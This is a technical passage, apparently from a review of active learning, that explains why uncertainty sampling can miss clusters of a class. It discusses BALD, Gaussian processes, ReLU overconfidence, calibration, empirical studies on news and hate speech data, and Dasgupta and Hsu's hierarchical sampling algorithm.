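The narrow set reproduces the ensemble's failure, with a score in B about 80 times lower than at 0. Under the wide set, B scores as uncertain, but C still scores higher. Suppose the learner therefore queries a point at −0.1 and gets a negative label. This label is about 1,300 times less probable under the model with its boundary at −4 than under the one with its boundary at 0. After reweighting, BALD at −3 falls from 0.51 bits to 0.008, and the predicted probability of a positive label there is 0.17%.

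Bayesian reweighting repeats CAL's mistake in a milder form. The calculation would be correct if one of the five models had generated the labels, but none did. Allowing a 5% chance that each label is flipped would reduce the factor from 1,300 to about 11. This would only delay the problem, because further negative labels from C would multiply the factor again. A prior that included models with three boundaries would keep the learner uncertain about B, provided the learner could represent that prior and compute with it.

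For neural networks, the weighted average is an approximation. The usual version of BALD gets its different models by Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one trained network each time it makes a prediction (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*). The models that BALD compares are therefore variants of one trained network.

Their experiments show little general advantage for BALD. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 65.9% accuracy after 100 rounds of querying, compared with 66.1% for least confidence. On house numbers, BALD reached 88.9% and least confidence 89.5%. BALD did better on pictures of clothing, reaching 80.8% compared with 79.6%. These are averages over whole test sets, so they cannot show whether either method missed a region.

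### Distance from the labels

A Gaussian process comes closer to measuring missing evidence. It is a Bayesian model of functions that assumes nearby inputs have similar values. A length scale ℓ sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. In standard regression with fixed settings, its predictive variance depends on where the labelled examples are, not on their labels. The variance is low near labelled examples and returns to its prior level far from them.

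The length scale ℓ determines what counts as far. With noise-free labels at −5 and 0 and a common form of similarity, exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for two points at distance d, the variance at −3 is 98% of its prior level if ℓ = 1, so a rule that queries where variance is high would tend to query B. If ℓ = 5, the variance is only 3% of its prior level, and B looks well covered although it has no labels. Learners often estimate ℓ from the labelled data, but two seeds at −5 and 5 provide no evidence for the shorter scale. The Gaussian process therefore still makes an assumption about B, but through the length scale instead of the model class.

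A short length scale is safer, but in high dimensions it leaves most unlabelled examples many length scales from any label, so nearly all have close to the maximum variance. Ranking them by variance then gives little information, and the queries resemble a random or evenly spread sample.

Common neural networks have the opposite tendency. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. The proof follows an input as it moves outward in a straight line from the origin:

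1. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate with distance.
3. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class pulls ahead without limit, and its predicted probability approaches 100%.

This holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical linear functions in a region, which is a mild condition. The earlier example of three clusters on a line is a special case, in which the logistic model was most confident about the cluster farthest from its boundary.

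Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by scaling up random noise images until a network gave one class 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

They also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, whose influence fades with distance from each training point, return to equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. The required distance depends on a width parameter γ, as it does on the length scale in a Gaussian process. With two classes and plausible values for the other constants, the probabilities are certain to lie between 45% and 55% beyond a distance of 2.2 if γ = 1. If γ = 0.04, this is certain only beyond 10.8, which is almost the full length of the 12-unit line in the four-group example.

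The theorem implies that, far out in a given direction, each ReLU network in an ensemble is almost certain of one class. The ensemble's average probability for a class is therefore close to the fraction of networks that predict it. With five networks and two classes, the average confidence approaches 100%, 80% or 60%. The ensemble is uncertain only if its members predict different classes there, and the theorem does not imply that they will.

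The theorem does not cover every missed region. B lies between two labelled groups, and images have a limited range of pixel values, so neither can move outward indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images from other datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

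They then trained networks to give every class equal probability when shown noise images, including noise altered to produce high confidence. Test error hardly changed, and the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. But its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other objects. A missed region in a pool is usually more like CIFAR-100 than the house numbers, because its examples come from the same source as the rest of the pool.

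Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem at large distances. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes such a change, which adds an extra class that represents none of the real ones. Its theorem guarantees that confidence in the real classes cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data, and in ReLU networks the extra class dominates them far enough away. A query rule could request labels for points where this class has a high probability. The guarantee again applies far from the data, so it doesn't cover a region such as B.

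### Can recalibration help where there are no labels?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among examples given an 80% chance of being positive, 80% are. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number chosen on held-out labelled data. With two classes, this changes the probabilities but keeps the examples in the same order of uncertainty, so uncertainty sampling would make the same next query.

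More flexible corrections can change the order, but calibration is measured on average over examples with similar predictions. In the four-group data, the logistic model with its boundary at 0 gives every point in A and B less than a 1% chance of being positive. A holds 45% of the data and B 5%, so 10% of the points in the two groups are positive. A correction that treats the groups together would raise every prediction in them to 10%. The model would then be calibrated on these points, but it would still be wrong about every point in B and more certain about B than about any point in C. Even this correction needs labels from B, because labels from A alone would confirm the original prediction.

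Bui and colleagues' method, CUSAL, estimates a calibration error for every unlabelled example and queries the one with the largest estimated error. It uses uncertainty only to break ties. To estimate the error, CUSAL takes labelled examples with similar predictions, averages their labels, and compares the average with the model's prediction for the unlabelled example.

CUSAL measures similarity between predictions, not between inputs. For a point at −3, the model predicts a 0.25% chance of a positive label. The labelled examples with the closest predictions come from A, and all are negative. CUSAL therefore estimates that the prediction is 0.25 percentage points too high, when it is actually 99.75 percentage points too low. B gets one of the lowest priorities in the pool.

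Bui and colleagues prove that their estimate becomes accurate as labels accumulate, even though the queried examples are distributed differently from the pool. The proof assumes that the label frequencies for a given input are the same in both sets, which is reasonable. It then assumes the same for a given prediction, which does not follow. For example, the model can predict 1% for two clusters when one is entirely negative and the other entirely positive. If all the labels come from the first cluster, the estimate converges to the wrong value for the second. Another theorem bounds the calibration error on the pool, but it assumes an unbiased estimate, which excludes this case.

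CUSAL performed well in ordinary tests. On handwritten digits, it reached 86.7% accuracy after ten rounds, compared with 83.1% for least confidence and 82.7% for random sampling. After 40 rounds, its lead over least confidence had shrunk to 0.4 percentage points. Better calibration may therefore help a learner choose among examples in regions where it already has labels. The tests provide little evidence about missed regions, because the seed set had the same number of examples from each class on every dataset except a deliberately unbalanced one. The digit seed set had two examples of each digit, so the learner could not begin with a class missing.

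## How often does it happen on real data?

Because a missed region yields no labels, researchers test for misses on datasets whose labels they already have. They hide the labels, let the learner query them, and check which parts of the data the final classifier gets wrong. The results vary widely, even with the same type of classifier and the same labelling budget. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) found that after uncertainty sampling, the classifier recognised 90% of the news articles on a topic that the seed set had omitted, but only 2% of the hate speech against groups that the seed set had omitted.

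### News categories that form several clusters

Velipasaoglu and colleagues, who reported that about a third of the relevant Reuters documents were in missed clusters, also published separate results for 43 categories of RCV1, a large archive of Reuters news. They split 400,001 articles at random into a pool and a test set. The smallest category contained 0.004% of the articles and the largest contained 47%. Each run started with five relevant and five irrelevant articles, drawn at random, and lasted 200 rounds. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the labelled examples on either side.

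Most of the final classifiers had high precision but much lower recall, as we would expect if they had missed clusters. Median precision over the 43 categories was 90%, and median recall was 53%. Recall was below 25% in 18 categories.

Low recall alone doesn't prove that uncertainty sampling missed a region. A category with 0.004% of the articles has only about 16 of them, so any learner would have had few examples to learn from. The evidence is better for a larger category, coded GVIO, where uncertainty sampling reached a recall of 54% and an SVM trained on all the labelled examples reached 77%. With the right labels, the model could therefore have recognised many of the articles it rejected.

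Velipasaoglu and colleagues also looked for the missing articles directly. After 50 rounds on GVIO, they searched the unlabelled articles for terms typical of the labelled ones. Relevant articles were about 15 times as common in the search results as in the whole pool, and the classifier was rejecting most of them.

They then used this search to help the learner find missed clusters. After 50 ordinary rounds, the learner finds the 100 terms that most distinguish labelled articles from unlabelled ones and keeps the ten that come closest to appearing in half of the labelled articles. It then restricts uncertainty sampling to articles containing at least one of these ten terms, and updates the list in every round. The idea is that a term from a known cluster may also occur in a missed one, alongside different terms.

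The repair raised recall by an average of 5.1% in relative terms, so a recall of 53% would become about 56%. GVIO gained far more, rising from 54% to about 69%, which closed roughly two thirds of the gap to the fully trained classifier. Only categories with between 0.04% and 4.3% of the articles benefited. The three largest categories lost a little accuracy, and the smallest ones gained nothing, although several of these had the lowest recall.

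### A rare class in running text

Tomanek and colleagues recorded the learner's confidence during a miss. Their task was named entity recognition, in which a classifier marks words that name something of a given type, such as a person. Each dataset had a common entity class, a rare one, and many words that belonged to neither.

They tried four kinds of seed set, each with 20 sentences:

- sentences drawn at random
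- sentences that mention the common class but not the rare one
- sentences with many mentions of the rare class
- sentences with no entities at all

To make a miss likely, they built a dataset by mixing newswire with biomedical text. The common class, types of cancer, had 9.4 times as many words as the rare class, people. No sentence mentioned both.

In one run on this dataset, the learner started from a seed set without entities and queried 200 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per round. It learned the common class but ignored the rare one for over 4,000 tokens, or more than 20 rounds. Tomanek and colleagues plotted the average margin for each true class, which requires already having the labels. The margin for the rare class stayed high during this time, so the learner was confident about these words while getting them wrong. After it queried a few of them by accident, the margin fell,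 it queried more of them, and its performance on the rare class rose steeply.

Tomanek and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so its length is weak evidence of typical delays. But averages over ten runs are consistent with it, since seed sets with many mentions of the rare class led to significantly better results on that class than the other three kinds, including random ones. About 7% of the sentences in the mixed dataset mention the rare class, so a random set of 20 has about a 23% chance of containing no mention of it.

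Labelling whole sentences can prevent such delays. The learner queries the sentences with the lowest average margin and receives a label for every word in them, so a sentence chosen for an uncertain mention of the common class may also provide labels for the rare class. In a biomedical dataset, 26% of the sentences that mention the common class also mention the rare class, and in a newswire dataset, 31% do. On the biomedical text, the learner was late to learn the rare class when it queried single tokens, but it learned both classes at about the same pace when it queried whole sentences.

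The benefit of querying whole sentences comes entirely from classes that occur together. On the mixed dataset, where they never do, a learner that queried whole sentences missed the rare class for almost 30,000 tokens, or about 1,200 sentences. The two delays are hard to compare in annotation time, because an annotator has to read the sentence to label one word in it, and labelling the remaining words may take little extra time.

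### Does a pretrained transformer avoid the problem?

The classifiers in these experiments worked from word counts or simple features such as capital letters. A modern language model starts with a representation learned from a very large amount of text. This representation might place the separate clusters of a class close together, so that a seed from one cluster would help the learner recognise the others. If it doesn't, fine-tuning on seeds from only one cluster could make the model confidently wrong about the rest.

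Silcock and Löwe designed their experiment to find out, with a focus on classes that make up about 1% of a collection, where a one-sided seed set is hard to avoid. Random sampling finds so few examples of such a class that people usually start with a keyword search. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous as a search term. "Birth control" seems precise, but the articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A researcher can't easily correct this bias, because anyone who knew what the search had missed would have searched for that too.

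Their main task was to recognise hate speech against religious groups in social media comments. The training data had 31,587 comments, of which 424 (1.34%) belonged to the target class. The seed set had 50 target comments and 50 others drawn at random. All 50 target comments were attacks on Muslims, the largest of eight groups. Comments against the other seven, including Jews, Christians and Hindus, made up 240 of the 424 target comments in the training data and 63 of the 110 in the test data.

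The second task used AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The target class combined two of these, World and Sports, and Silcock and Löwe removed articles from it until it made up 1% of the data. All 50 target articles in the seed set came from World.

In both tasks, the learner fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained transformer, and made ten rounds of 100 queries. The final classifier therefore had 1,100 labels. Silcock and Löwe repeated each combination of task and strategy 25 times with different seed sets. They compared random sampling with eight strategies:

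- **Least confidence and BALD** use the classifier's uncertainty, with Monte Carlo dropout supplying the different models for BALD.
- **Core-Set** queries the documents farthest from any labelled document in the classifier's internal representation.
- **BADGE** looks for a batch of documents that are both uncertain and different from one another.
- **Contrastive active learning** queries documents whose predictions differ most from those of their nearest labelled neighbours.
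- **Discriminative active learning (DAL)** trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then queries those that it most confidently identifies as unlabelled. It selects each batch in 20 steps and retrains the second classifier after each step, which keeps the batch from filling up with similar documents.
- **Two balanced versions of DAL** use the main classifier's predictions to even out the number of target and non-target documents that DAL chooses from.

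The table shows recall on the omitted groups or topic, recall on the group in the seed set, and F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

| Strategy | Hate speech, omitted groups | Hate speech, seed group | Hate speech, F1 | AG News, omitted topic | AG News, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
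| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| DAL | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On AG News, the one-sided seed set did almost no harm. Every strategy except random sampling produced a classifier that recognised at least 86% of the Sports articles, even though the seed set contained none.

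On hate speech, the classifier recognised about one of the 63 test comments against omitted groups after least confidence sampling, 11 after random sampling and 35 after DAL. After BALD, it recognised more than after least confidence, but only about half as many as after random sampling. This fits the earlier argument that comparing variants of one trained network does little to reveal a region that none of them has labels for.

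Most of these differences don't show up in F1. DAL's F1 was only 0.03 higher than random sampling's, but its recall on the omitted groups was more than three times as high. None of the classifiers was good at the task. Even after DAL, most of the comments the classifier flagged were not in the target class.

### Why did least confidence do so badly?

Silcock and Löwe explain the result by the same mechanism as in simpler models: the first classifier confidently puts attacks on the omitted groups in the non-target class, so least-confidence sampling seldom queries them.

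The counts of queried documents support part of this explanation. Least confidence found 69 more target comments, and about 27 of them (39%) were against omitted groups. It therefore found 11% of the omitted-group comments in the pool, compared with about 31% of the remaining comments against Muslims. DAL instead queried 94 comments against omitted groups (39% of those in the pool) and only seven against Muslims (about 5%).

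But a lack of queries can't be the whole explanation. Random sampling would find only about eight comments against omitted groups in 1,000 queries, on average. Least confidence found more than three times as many and still produced a far worse classifier for those groups. Its recall for attacks on Muslims was also lower, at 10% compared with 49% for random sampling, even though every run started with 50 such comments.

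A control experiment shows that the one-sided seed set wasn't the main cause of the low recall. Least confidence led to a recall of 6% on the target class as a whole with that seed set, and 5% when Silcock and Löwe drew the 50 target comments from all eight groups. The one-sided seed set may explain why recall was lower for the omitted groups than for the included group, but not why it was so low for all of them. Least confidence selected about 930 non-target comments that were hard for the classifier to distinguish from hate speech. Training on so many of these may have taught it to label almost every comment as non-target, though Silcock and Löwe didn't test this.

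Their explanation for the difference between the two tasks is that the classifier separated the target class well on AG News, where a few labelled Sports articles were enough for it to learn the topic. Of the unlabelled documents it assigned to the target class, 50% to 60% belonged there on AG News, but only about 10% on hate speech. Strategies that rely on the classifier's predictions were therefore using much less accurate ones in the hate speech task. This would also explain why both balanced versions of DAL, which use those predictions to divide the pool, recovered less than plain DAL.

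DAL doesn't use predicted probabilities, but that can't be the only reason for its success, because Core-Set doesn't use them either and did no better than random sampling on the omitted groups. Silcock and Löwe have no explanation for this difference. On easier data, DAL did worse than least confidence. On AG News it found 83 target articles, compared with 219 for least confidence, and its F1 was 0.10 lower.

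The experiment covers two datasets, one classifier and one budget. Its seed sets are more one-sided than most keyword searches would produce, and its test sets contain few documents from the omitted groups. The result for least-confidence sampling on hate speech is still clear over 25 runs, but two datasets are too few to show how common such results are.

### Evidence that uncertainty sampling finds rare examples

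Uncertainty sampling has also done very well on data with far rarer classes. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, used it to find pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning. Their pool had 38 billion pairs, and about one in 300,000 was a match. In a second task, WikiQA, the goal was to match questions with sentences that answer them, and about one pair in 53,000 matched.

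The learner chose its seed set using BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each question into a list of numbers. It started with the 2,048 pairs whose two lists were most similar. It then fine-tuned BERT on the labels, searched for the pairs it was least sure about, and repeated this for ten rounds with growing batches.

With 232,100 labels, uncertainty sampling found 87,594 matching Quora pairs, about 70% of those in the pool, while random sampling found one. A fixed ranking, which labels the pairs that the original BERT rates most similar, found 16,422. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 32.5% for uncertainty sampling, 25.1% for the fixed ranking and 2.8% for random sampling. On WikiQA, the figures were 20.1%, 8.2% and 1.3%.

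These results show that a learner can cope with extreme rarity, but they don't rule out that it missed something. About 37,000 matching Quora pairs remained unlabelled, and average precision doesn't show whether they were scattered or had something in common. The search was also limited to the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each question, so a matching pair that BERT placed far apart could never be chosen for labelling.

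Misses are also less likely on this task because the classifier bases its prediction on a single number, the similarity between the two questions. A pair of questions about mortgages and a pair about football should both get a high similarity if the questions in each pair ask the same thing. Matches on a new topic therefore don't form a separate cluster on this scale.

In *Mind the User!*, Romberg (2023) fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets with many classes of unequal size, starting with 50 random examples and adding 50 in each of 20 rounds. To measure whether a strategy favoured rare classes, she calculated the share of the pool that belonged to other classes for each queried example, then averaged these shares. A high score means that many queries went to rare classes.

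Uncertainty sampling had the highest scores. Least confidence averaged 0.92 over the six datasets, compared with 0.86 for Core-Set and 0.82 for random sampling. The difference was largest on a set of requests to an airline travel system, where more than half belong to one class. Least confidence scored 0.84 there and random sampling 0.44. Least confidence also found an example of every class in eight rounds on average, while random sampling needed about 27.

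Even a rule that is among the best at finding rare classes in general can sometimes take a long time to find one of them. On TREC-50, a dataset that sorts questions into 46 types, least confidence found every type in about 16 rounds on average. Querying by margin, which Romberg calls "breaking ties", is one of those generally good rules and gave consistently strong F1 scores, but it failed to find every type within the 20 rounds. When Romberg let the experiment continue, margin needed 28 rounds on average. The worst run took 60 rounds, or about 3,000 labels from a pool of 4,163 questions.

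### When random sampling wins for other reasons

Uncertainty sampling sometimes does worse than random sampling even when it misses no region. In *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) compared the two on 15 datasets with many features, using logistic regression and at most one label for every four features. Random sampling often had the lower error when there were few labels, and its advantage tended to be larger on datasets with more features.

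To check whether a poor early model was responsible, they had the learner measure uncertainty by the distance to the true boundary, which they estimated by training on all the labels. This learner can't start with false confidence from a bad seed set, but it still did worse than random sampling at several small budgets.

Tifrea and colleagues argue that labels near the true boundary are less informative. Suppose one feature determines the class and the other 999 are noise. Near the boundary, the useful feature is close to zero for both classes, so a classifier with only 100 labelled points can separate the classes by a wider margin if it relies partly on the noise. Points farther from the boundary differ clearly in the useful feature, so training on them makes the classifier rely on it. Random sampling includes many such points, while uncertainty sampling avoids them. When the researchers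 removed the 25% or 50% of examples closest to the boundary from the pool, uncertainty sampling improved and beat random sampling at many budgets.

Label noise near the boundary is another cause. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner that classifies points on a line using a threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. In each round, it queries a point at the threshold. Whichever label comes back, the average of that class moves towards the threshold, so the two averages keep getting closer.

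Suppose the averages start at −1 and 1, with one example each, and the best threshold is 0. The first query, at 0, is labeled as the left-hand class, which moves that class's average to −0.5 and the threshold to 0.25. If the classes overlap, a point at 0.25 can also belong to the left-hand class. A run of such labels can push the left-hand average above 0. The learner can then never return to the best threshold, because all its later queries lie between the two averages.

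Penzel and colleagues prove that the learner always settles on some threshold, which is the right one if the classes don't overlap but can be wrong if they do. In 1,000 simulated runs with overlapping classes, the chance that the learner could still reach the best threshold fell steadily over 500 queries. Results were almost the same with a pool of 25,000 examples as with an unlimited supply.

This learner goes wrong where it has the most labels, which is the opposite of missing a region. Penzel and colleagues offer their analysis as a first step towards explaining why uncertainty sampling often does worse than expected with deep networks, though they didn't test one. Both studies imply that lower overall accuracy than random sampling is not evidence of a missed region. Showing that a region was missed requires measuring the error in the parts of the data that the learner left out.

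### Which conditions make a miss likely?

Rarity increases the risk, but a learner can also miss examples that are not very rare. In another test on TREC-50, Romberg kept only the classes with at least 20 examples. Random sampling and Core-Set then found every class within the budget, so extreme rarity had probably caused their earlier failures. Querying by margin still failed, and so did least confidence and contrastive active learning, which had both found every class before. Romberg left the reason for future work.

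A seed set that leaves out a whole group is more dangerous than one with the wrong proportions, because it can produce false confidence. Mussmann and colleagues tried starting from Quora's original dataset, in which matching pairs are far more common than in the pool. At first, nearly all the pairs with uncertain predictions turned out not to match, so the learner found few new matches. But its mistake showed up as uncertainty, and later rounds corrected it. Average precision ended up about as high as with the usual seed set.

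The third condition is a class made of separate clusters, as in the missed cluster effect. Silcock and Löwe report that *Inactive Learning?* (Attenberg and Provost, 2011) observed such misses within a rare class and warned that overall scores conceal them. A class with only one name can still be split this way, as with hate speech against different religions. In practice, nobody has labels for the subgroups, so such a miss tends to stay hidden unless someone audits the classifier separately.

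The last condition is a representation that leads the learner to confidently assign the omitted cluster to the wrong class. Lang, Kottke and colleagues, in *Investigating Exploratory Capabilities of Uncertainty Sampling using SVMs in Active Learning*, varied the representation while keeping the data the same. They generated three round clusters, two from one class and one from the other. The seed set had one example of each class, which left one cluster undiscovered. An SVM then made 50 queries. They repeated this 200 times with each of four kernels, the functions an SVM uses to measure how similar two examples are.

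With the best settings, every run with a radial basis function (RBF) or Laplacian kernel found the third cluster. With a polynomial kernel, 0% to 23% of runs found it, depending on how much the clusters overlapped, and with a sigmoid kernel, 7% to 22% did. Under the RBF and Laplacian kernels, similarity fades with distance, as in the RBF networks described earlier, so an example far from every labeled example can end up close to the boundary. Under a polynomial kernel, such an example can get a very high score for the wrong class.

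This protection depends on the settings, and with mediocre ones, an SVM with the RBF kernel found the third cluster in only 56% to 64% of runs. Lang and colleagues chose the best settings using 50 additional labelled examples, which a learner with two labels would not have. Round clusters also suit the RBF and Laplacian kernels particularly well. On four real datasets, they compared accuracy but not discovery, and random sampling beat uncertainty sampling in quite a few cases. They concluded that choosing an SVM doesn't remove the need for deliberate exploration.

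No single condition is enough to cause a miss. In the AG News experiment, the learner recovered despite a rare class, a completely one-sided seed set and a class made up of two different topics. The hate speech experiment had the same three conditions, but its classifier could barely distinguish the target class from everything else. That difference may well have decided the outcome, though Silcock and Löwe could not rule out other explanations with only two datasets.

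## How does hierarchical sampling avoid missing a region?

Lang and colleagues concluded that choosing a good classifier doesn't remove the need for deliberate exploration. Dasgupta and Hsu's hierarchical sampling makes exploration part of the query rule. It manages sampling bias by controlling which regions the queries come from. Dasgupta's *Recent advances in active learning* lists DHM's approach and importance weighting as other ways to manage this bias.

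Hierarchical sampling groups the pool into clusters before it has any labels. It then assesses each cluster using only the labels of points drawn at random from it. The standard form doesn't use a classifier to choose queries, so it can't assign high confidence to a group just because the group lies far from a decision boundary.

### A tree built without labels

The algorithm starts from a binary tree in which each leaf is a single example, the root contains the whole pool, and every node in between is a cluster combining its two children. In their experiments, Dasgupta and Hsu built the tree with Ward's method, which starts with every example in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. Dasgupta explains that each merger is chosen to add the least to the k-means cost, which is the total squared distance between the examples and the centres of their clusters.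 A pool of 10,000 examples gives a tree of 19,999 nodes, though the learner may use only a few near the top.

A tree is useful because nobody knows in advance how many clusters will match the labels. The same data may divide well into ten clusters and also into twenty. The tree contains many such divisions, called prunings. Each pruning is a set of nodes that together cover every example exactly once.

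For the four-group data, Dasgupta and Hsu draw a tree whose root splits into {A,B} and {C,D}, and {C,D} splits into C and D. Suppose also that {A,B} splits into A and B, and that C splits at its midpoint.

| Node | Weight | Share of positives | Error with majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| {A,B} | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| {C,D} | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| A | 45% | 0% | 0% |
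| B | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 45% | 100% | 0% |

A node's weight is its share of the pool. The learner knows the weights exactly, because counting examples doesn't require labels, but it has to estimate the last two columns.

### The query loop

The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with the root as the pruning and gives it an arbitrary label.
2. It chooses a node of the current pruning, draws a point at random from that node, and queries the point's label.
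3. It adds the label to the counts of every node on the path from the point up to the chosen node.
4. After a batch of queries, it works through the tree from the bottom to the top and replaces a node of the pruning with its descendants if their estimated error is lower.
5. When the budget runs out, it gives all the points in each cluster the label that it currently assigns to that cluster, normally the majority label among its queries.

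The result is a label for every example in the pool, and people can use these labels to train any classifier they like.

Dasgupta sets out three rules that keep the estimates valid. Under the first, the learner chooses a cluster, but the point to be labeled is drawn from it at random. With two classes, each query is then like tossing a biased coin whose probability of heads is the cluster's share of positives. A few queries give a rough estimate of this share, and more queries improve it.

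The second rule is that clusters may split but never merge or exchange points. A random point from {C,D} that falls in C is also a random point from C, so every label stays useful after a split. The counting in step 3 stops at the chosen node because, once C and D are separate clusters, the learner may query C far more often than D. Adding those labels to the counts for {C,D} would make C look like a larger part of {C,D} than it is.

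The third rule is that a split must not depend on the labels already seen. Suppose a cluster contains positives and negatives in equal numbers, scattered at random, and the learner has ten labels from it. If it could use those labels to draw a border, it could separate the labeled positives from the labeled negatives. Both parts would look pure, but each would still be half positive. A tree built before any labels are seen can't fit its borders to them.

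Herbst and Huang (2019), in *Bounded Expectation of Label Assignment*, relax this last rule because clusters based only on the inputs may not match the labels. They split clusters with a supervised model and randomly assign each new label to one of two sets. They use one set to guide the split and the other to estimate how pure the resulting clusters are. This avoids overstating the quality of a split, but only about half of the new labels count towards the estimates.

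### When does a cluster split?

If the learner knew the majority label of every node, splitting could never increase the error. It could split until every point was its own cluster, with no errors. In practice, it has to estimate each majority from few labels, and nodes further down the tree have fewer. Dasgupta and Hsu use four quantities to decide how far down the learner can safely go.

The confidence interval prevents a small sample from counting as proof. If a label makes up a share p of the n labels drawn from a node, its true share should lie within about

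1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p, with the interval cut off at 0 and 1. Five labels that all agree give an interval from 0.8 to 1, and twenty give 0.95 to 1. Four labels that split evenly give 0 to 1, which says nothing about the cluster.

This formula is rough and rather optimistic. Dasgupta and Hsu describe computing the limit from the binomial distribution as the most accurate approach, and this gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.55 for five agreeing labels and 0.86 for twenty. The intervals in their proof are wider still because they have to hold for all nodes, labels and times at once. Their first term is (5/n) ln(1/δ′), where δ′ shrinks as the learner makes more queries and goes deeper into the tree.

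The admissibility test stops the learner from descending below a node too early. A label is admissible for a node if its highest plausible error is less than β times the lowest plausible error of every other label. Dasgupta and Hsu used β = 2. With two classes, let L be the lower limit on a label's share of the node's points. The label's highest plausible error is 1 − L, and the other label's lowest plausible error is L, because it is wrong on exactly the points that the first label gets right. The test is therefore 1 − L < 2L, or L > 1/3.

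The learner may split a node only if at least one label has passed this test there, and a label that has passed once remains admissible. Under the rough formula, a pure cluster needs two queried labels to pass, and an evenly mixed one needs twenty. With a threshold of 1/2 instead of 1/3, an evenly mixed cluster would generally fail however many labels it had, even though such clusters most need splitting. With the wider intervals from the proof and a permitted failure probability of 5%, even a pure cluster two levels below the root would need roughly 140 labels after 1,000 queries.

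The adjusted error keeps a cluster with few sampled labels from appearing error-free. For an admissible label, it is the share of the cluster's sampled labels that disagree with it. For any other label it is 1, as if that label were wrong for every point in the cluster. Without this adjustment, a cluster with only one sampled label would have an estimated error of zero, and the learner could appear to make no errors by splitting the tree into such clusters.

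The score combines these estimates to decide between keeping a node whole and splitting it. For a node v with children a and b, the score s(v) is the smaller of two numbers:

- the lowest adjusted error of any label for v as a whole
- (w_a/w_v) s(a) + (w_b/w_v) s(b), where w is a node's weight, provided v has an admissible label

Because each child counts in proportion to its weight, a small pure child isn't enough to justify a split that leaves a large part of the cluster unexamined. The definition is recursive, so the learner can calculate the scores and find the best pruning in a single pass from the leaves upward.

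For example, suppose the learner has 19 negative labels from A and one positive label from B. As one cluster, {A,B} has an adjusted error of 1/20, or 5%. If it splits, A has an adjusted error of 0, but B has only one label, too few to make "positive" admissible, so its adjusted error is 1. The split scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%, so the cluster stays whole. A second positive label from B makes "positive" admissible there. The split's score then drops to 0 and the whole cluster's error rises to 2/21, or about 10%, so {A,B} splits.

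A split can also happen when one child has no admissible label, if the improvement in the other child is large enough. The child without one then takes an admissible label of its parent until it has enough labels of its own.

### Which cluster gets the next query?

The simplest selection rule chooses each node with probability proportional to its weight, which is similar to random sampling from the pool. Dasgupta and Hsu's active rule instead makes the probability proportional to

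w_v × (1 − L_v),

where L_v is the lower limit on the share of the cluster's current label. The second factor is an upper bound on the cluster's error, so the product is the largest share of the pool that the learner could plausibly be mislabelling in that cluster. Large clusters and mixed clusters both attract queries.

If all n labels from a cluster agree, its product is w_v/n under the rough formula. This shrinks with each agreeing label but never reaches zero. Dasgupta and Hsu considered ignoring clusters that look pure. This would save labels if the clusters were pure, but they thought it imprudent in general because only further sampling could reveal that they weren't. They describe the continued queries in these clusters as "cautionary exploration".

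It matters that the rule uses the lower limit. A cluster whose labels all agree has an upper limit of 1, so with the upper limit its product would be zero, and it would not get another query while any other cluster had a positive product. This would bring back missed regions. One passage in Dasgupta and Hsu's paper does have the upper limit, but this is apparently a misprint, since their analysis later uses the lower limit. Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *A tutorial on active learning*, also give the rule with the lower limit.

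Dasgupta and Hsu mention another option, which uses a classifier to choose clusters. The learner fits the classifier to the current cluster labels, then counts how many points in each cluster the classifier predicts to be positive and how many negative. The learner chooses a cluster with probability proportional to the smaller count, which favours clusters that the decision boundary passes through. In the four-group data, a boundary near 0 would leave {A,B} entirely on the negative side, so its smaller count would be zero and the learner would not query it.

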